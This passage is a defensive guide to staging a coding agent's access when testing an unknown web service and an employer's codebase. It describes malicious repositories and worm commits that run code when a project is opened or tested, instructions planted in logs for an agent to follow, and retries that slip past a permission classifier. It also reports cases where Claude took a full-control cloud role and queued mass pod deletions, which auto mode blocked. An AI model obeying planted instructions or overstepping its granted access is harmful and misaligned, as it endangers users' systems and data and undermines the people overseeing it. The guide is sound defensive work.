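Suppose a manager finds a small web service on a public code host and wants to know whether the company could use it. The service makes thumbnails from uploaded images, and nobody at the company knows its author. A developer has to get its tests passing with a coding agent's help, and the company may later run it in a test environment. The hazards in this fictional example come from real cases.

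Microsoft describes a campaign in which attackers disguised malicious repositories as ordinary web projects and job-interview exercises. The attackers' code could run when a developer trusted the folder in VS Code, started the application's development server, or started its backend. Starting the backend also sent the program's environment variables to the attackers. The attackers could then browse the machine's folders and copy files. Opening the folder safely would not have protected a developer who later started the server on the same machine.

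### A stranger's web service

The developer clones the repository instead of downloading an archive, which could carry dangerous Git settings. She does this in a new virtual machine where she hasn't logged in to anything. The agent's access then follows the table of stages given earlier, with adjustments for a stranger's code (the harness keeps its own connection to the model throughout):

| Stage | Read | Write | Run | Contact | Authenticate to |
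|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Repository | Nothing | Search and listing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. Isolated work | Repository, installed tools | Disposable copy | Build and tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Fetching | As stage 2 | Disposable copy | Nothing while the harness installs packages | One public registry, through the harness | Nothing |
| 4. Test services | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
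| 5. Proposed changes | As stage 2 | Disposable copy | As stage 2 | Nothing; the developer pushes | Nothing |
| 6. Supervised deployment | Release and its logs | Nothing | One deployment request | Deployment service | Deployment service, for this release only |

At stage 1, the agent explains how the service works. The harness lists the one MCP server that would start if she trusted the project, and leaves it off. A hostile repository could still mislead the agent about what the code does.

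She decides on the move to stage 2 using evidence about the sandbox rather than the code. From inside the sandbox, she tries to write to a folder outside the project and to look up a website's address, and both attempts fail. The lookup test matters because, as eWeek reports, the harmful part of the 0DIN demonstration arrived through such a lookup.

At stage 2, the tests fail because packages are missing. The packages in the error messages match those in the project's lock file, which lists exact versions, so she approves stage 3. Hostile code running at stage 2 could damage the disposable copy, detect the sandbox and do nothing suspicious, or alter a build script that she might later run elsewhere.

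### A refused promotion

The harness pauses the agent and installs the packages. One package's installation script tries to contact a host that appears in neither the lock file nor the documentation. The proxy blocks the connection, the installation fails, and the agent suggests adding the host to the permitted list.

She refuses. Some packages download a prebuilt library this way, so the host may be legitimate, but she doesn't know who runs it, and a successful installation wouldn't show her what else it had sent. OpenAI applies a similar policy to its own use of Codex, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

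The task can continue because the permitted registry offers another image library that does the same job. Such substitutes are often available. Davidovich and colleagues found that the reference solutions in their benchmark used 30 domains. Their strict policy blocked 21 of them, but those blocks alone made only one task impossible.

However, agents can be slow to look for a substitute. In the same study, runs that hit a blocked site averaged 10.5 refused connections, so the harness should tell the agent that the host will stay blocked. The developer should check the substitute's name and publisher before the harness installs it.

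The permitted registry could still serve a malicious package, which could send data out in its requests to the registry. But the virtual machine holds no login credentials or company code, so there is little to steal.

### From passing tests to a test environment

Once the packages are in place, the harness closes the network and the agent returns to stage 2. Two tests need a database, so the harness starts an empty one inside the virtual machine. The agent therefore doesn't need stage 4. It fixes the remaining failures and the tests pass.

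At stage 5, the developer reads the agent's changes, runs a few checks of her own and, from outside the virtual machine, pushes the result to a new company repository. Her review covers the agent's changes but not the files the stranger wrote, which could still be malicious. Either someone has to review the whole service or the company has to deploy it as if it were malicious.

The owner of the test environment decides whether to allow stage 6, based on evidence that the environment has its own account, contains no real data, can't reach internal systems and blocks outgoing connections. A colleague then approves the one release.

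At this point, the service's access matters more than the agent's. Deploying the service starts its backend, and starting the backend was one of the triggers in the campaign Microsoft described. A hostile service could read any password or cloud identity that the test environment supplies. If the environment supplies only dummy values and blocks outgoing connections, the service could do little outside it. If the environment shares a database with other teams, the environment's owner should refuse the release.

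The service could also write instructions for the agent into its logs. The agent might follow them, but its role covers only one release, and a person has to approve that release.

### A demotion after an update

Three weeks later, the author publishes an update that changes the MCP server's command and the test script. The harness detects that the files' hashes have changed, so it revokes the agent's deployment role, keeps the MCP server off and returns the agent to stage 2 with the network closed. The developer reads both changes and repeats the isolated run before allowing any more access.

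This precaution would be worthwhile even if she trusted the author. In June 2026, a worm pushed the same malicious commit to five of Florescu's public repositories within 49 seconds (Florescu, 2026). The commit was labeled a routine dependency update and appeared to come from GitHub's own automation. Its code would run when a developer ran the project's tests or opened the project in VS Code or one of several coding agents.

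Current agents may not make this demotion for her. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a maintainer who switches to a contributor's branch and opens Claude Code to review it. Claude Code then starts an MCP server that the contributor defined. Anthropic defended this behavior much as it had in its reply to Mindgard, adding that trust in a folder extends to other branches. According to Mindgard, Codex already calculates a fingerprint of a project's configuration but doesn't use it to revoke earlier trust. Until that changes, the developer can fetch each update into a new virtual machine and compare the configuration files before she starts the agent.

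### Likelihood and loss

Suppose the agent proposes one dangerous command during this work. In Anthropic's tester study, people approved 86.4 percent of such commands, and auto mode's classifier allowed 11.0 percent. The expected loss is:

expected loss = chance that the command passes × loss if it runs

This example assumes a loss of 100 units if the command can use the developer's cloud and source-host logins, and 1 unit if it has no credentials and can only damage a disposable machine. Both values are made up to show the arithmetic.

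| | Person approves | Classifier approves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's logins within reach | 0.864 × 100 = 86.4 | 0.110 × 100 = 11.0 |
| No credentials, disposable machine | 0.864 × 1 = 0.86 | 0.110 × 1 = 0.11 |

Removing the credentials reduces the damage each dangerous command does, though the approver still lets the same share through. Replacing the person with the classifier divides the expected loss by about 7.8, so removing credentials helps more whenever it reduces the possible loss by a larger factor. With these values, the expected loss is lower when a careless person supervises an agent without credentials than when the classifier supervises an agent with them.

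In the study, 10.4 percent of commands passed both approvers. Multiplying the two rates gives a lower figure, 9.5 percent, because the approvers' mistakes overlapped slightly more than chance would predict.

The 11 percent isn't a reliable estimate for a hostile repository, because a miss rate depends on the commands being reviewed as well as on the approver. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the 17 percent that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions, particularly because auto mode didn't check file edits.

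The study's commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker can look for commands that the classifier misses and try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 11 percent chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.89³). If the classifier blocked all three in a row, Claude Code would go back to asking the user, who may approve the next one.

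Some hostile code may run when the harness opens the folder, or inside a test the user has approved, without an approver ever seeing a dangerous command. Of the two protections in the calculation, only limiting what the code can reach helps in these cases.

### The same task in an employer's codebase

Now suppose the developer joins a new company and has to get the tests passing in its order-processing service, then deploy a fix to the test environment. Her colleagues wrote and reviewed the service's thousands of files, but she doesn't know which live systems the code connects to.

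| Stage | What the agent gets | Can it be shorter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | The repository, without real environment files | Yes; the agent mainly needs to list the addresses and services the code uses |
| 2 and 3. Isolated work and fetching | A container, a writable copy, and the company's package registry through a credential broker | Yes; the company can approve the registry in advance and merge the two stages |
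| 4. Test services | One test database, with a credential that lasts an hour | No; its owner has to confirm what it is |
| 5. Proposed changes | Permission to push a branch and open a pull request in one repository | Partly; the agent can push, but someone has to explain what a push triggers |
| 6. Supervised deployment | One release request, with no access to edit files | No; a mistaken release does the same harm whoever wrote the code |

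This version is most likely to go wrong at stage 4. Twelve tests fail because they can't reach a database called "orders-dev". An agent that had inherited the developer's access might connect to it and reset its tables. The developer instead asks the database's owner, who explains that the sales team uses it for demonstrations. The owner gives her the address of a disposable copy, and the agent gets access to that.

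Anthropic reports similar mistakes inside the company, with no attacker involved. In one case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs. Auto mode blocked both, but if it hadn't, a narrow role would have limited the damage.

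Stage 5 can be quicker because the agent can push its own branch. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the GitHub credential outside the virtual machine, and its proxy rejects branch deletions. But GitHub applies the repository's branch rules to the account the user connected, so if that account can bypass a rule, the session can too. An administrator should therefore connect a more limited account.

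Under the demotion rule, a change to files that start programs should still return the agent to isolated work until someone has read the change, because an attacker could use a colleague's stolen account to make a commit like the one in Florescu's repositories.

### Set-up time, failed tasks and interruptions

No study cited here measured how long a staged set-up takes. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. An employer can reduce that work by preparing one container and one set of roles for everyone who works on the service. For a stranger's project, a standard virtual machine without credentials is quicker to prepare than a custom set of permissions.

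Some tasks will fail, as in the tests of temporary grants and sandbox restrictions described earlier, and others will take longer and cost more. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, successful runs under the strict policy took 13 percent longer and used 26 percent more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. On tasks whose usual solution no longer worked, they took 36 percent longer and used 70 percent more tokens. There was no measurable increase on the other tasks. A team should therefore allow restricted agents more time.

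The stages also interrupt people. The stranger's project needs seven decisions before its first release:

- The developer accepts that project code will run in the sandbox.
- She approves the missing packages.
- She refuses the unknown host.
- She approves the substitute package.
- She reviews the agent's changes.
- The test environment's owner confirms that it is suitable.
- A colleague approves the release.

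The employer's project needs only five human actions. The developer starts the container and reviews the changes, while colleagues identify the test database, explain what a push triggers and approve the release. These actions may take longer, because three depend on colleagues being available.

If interruptions are too frequent, people may stop using the stages. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in bypass mode. The developer should therefore let the agent edit and test freely inside the sandbox, and be interrupted only for new hosts, new credentials and changes that leave the sandbox.
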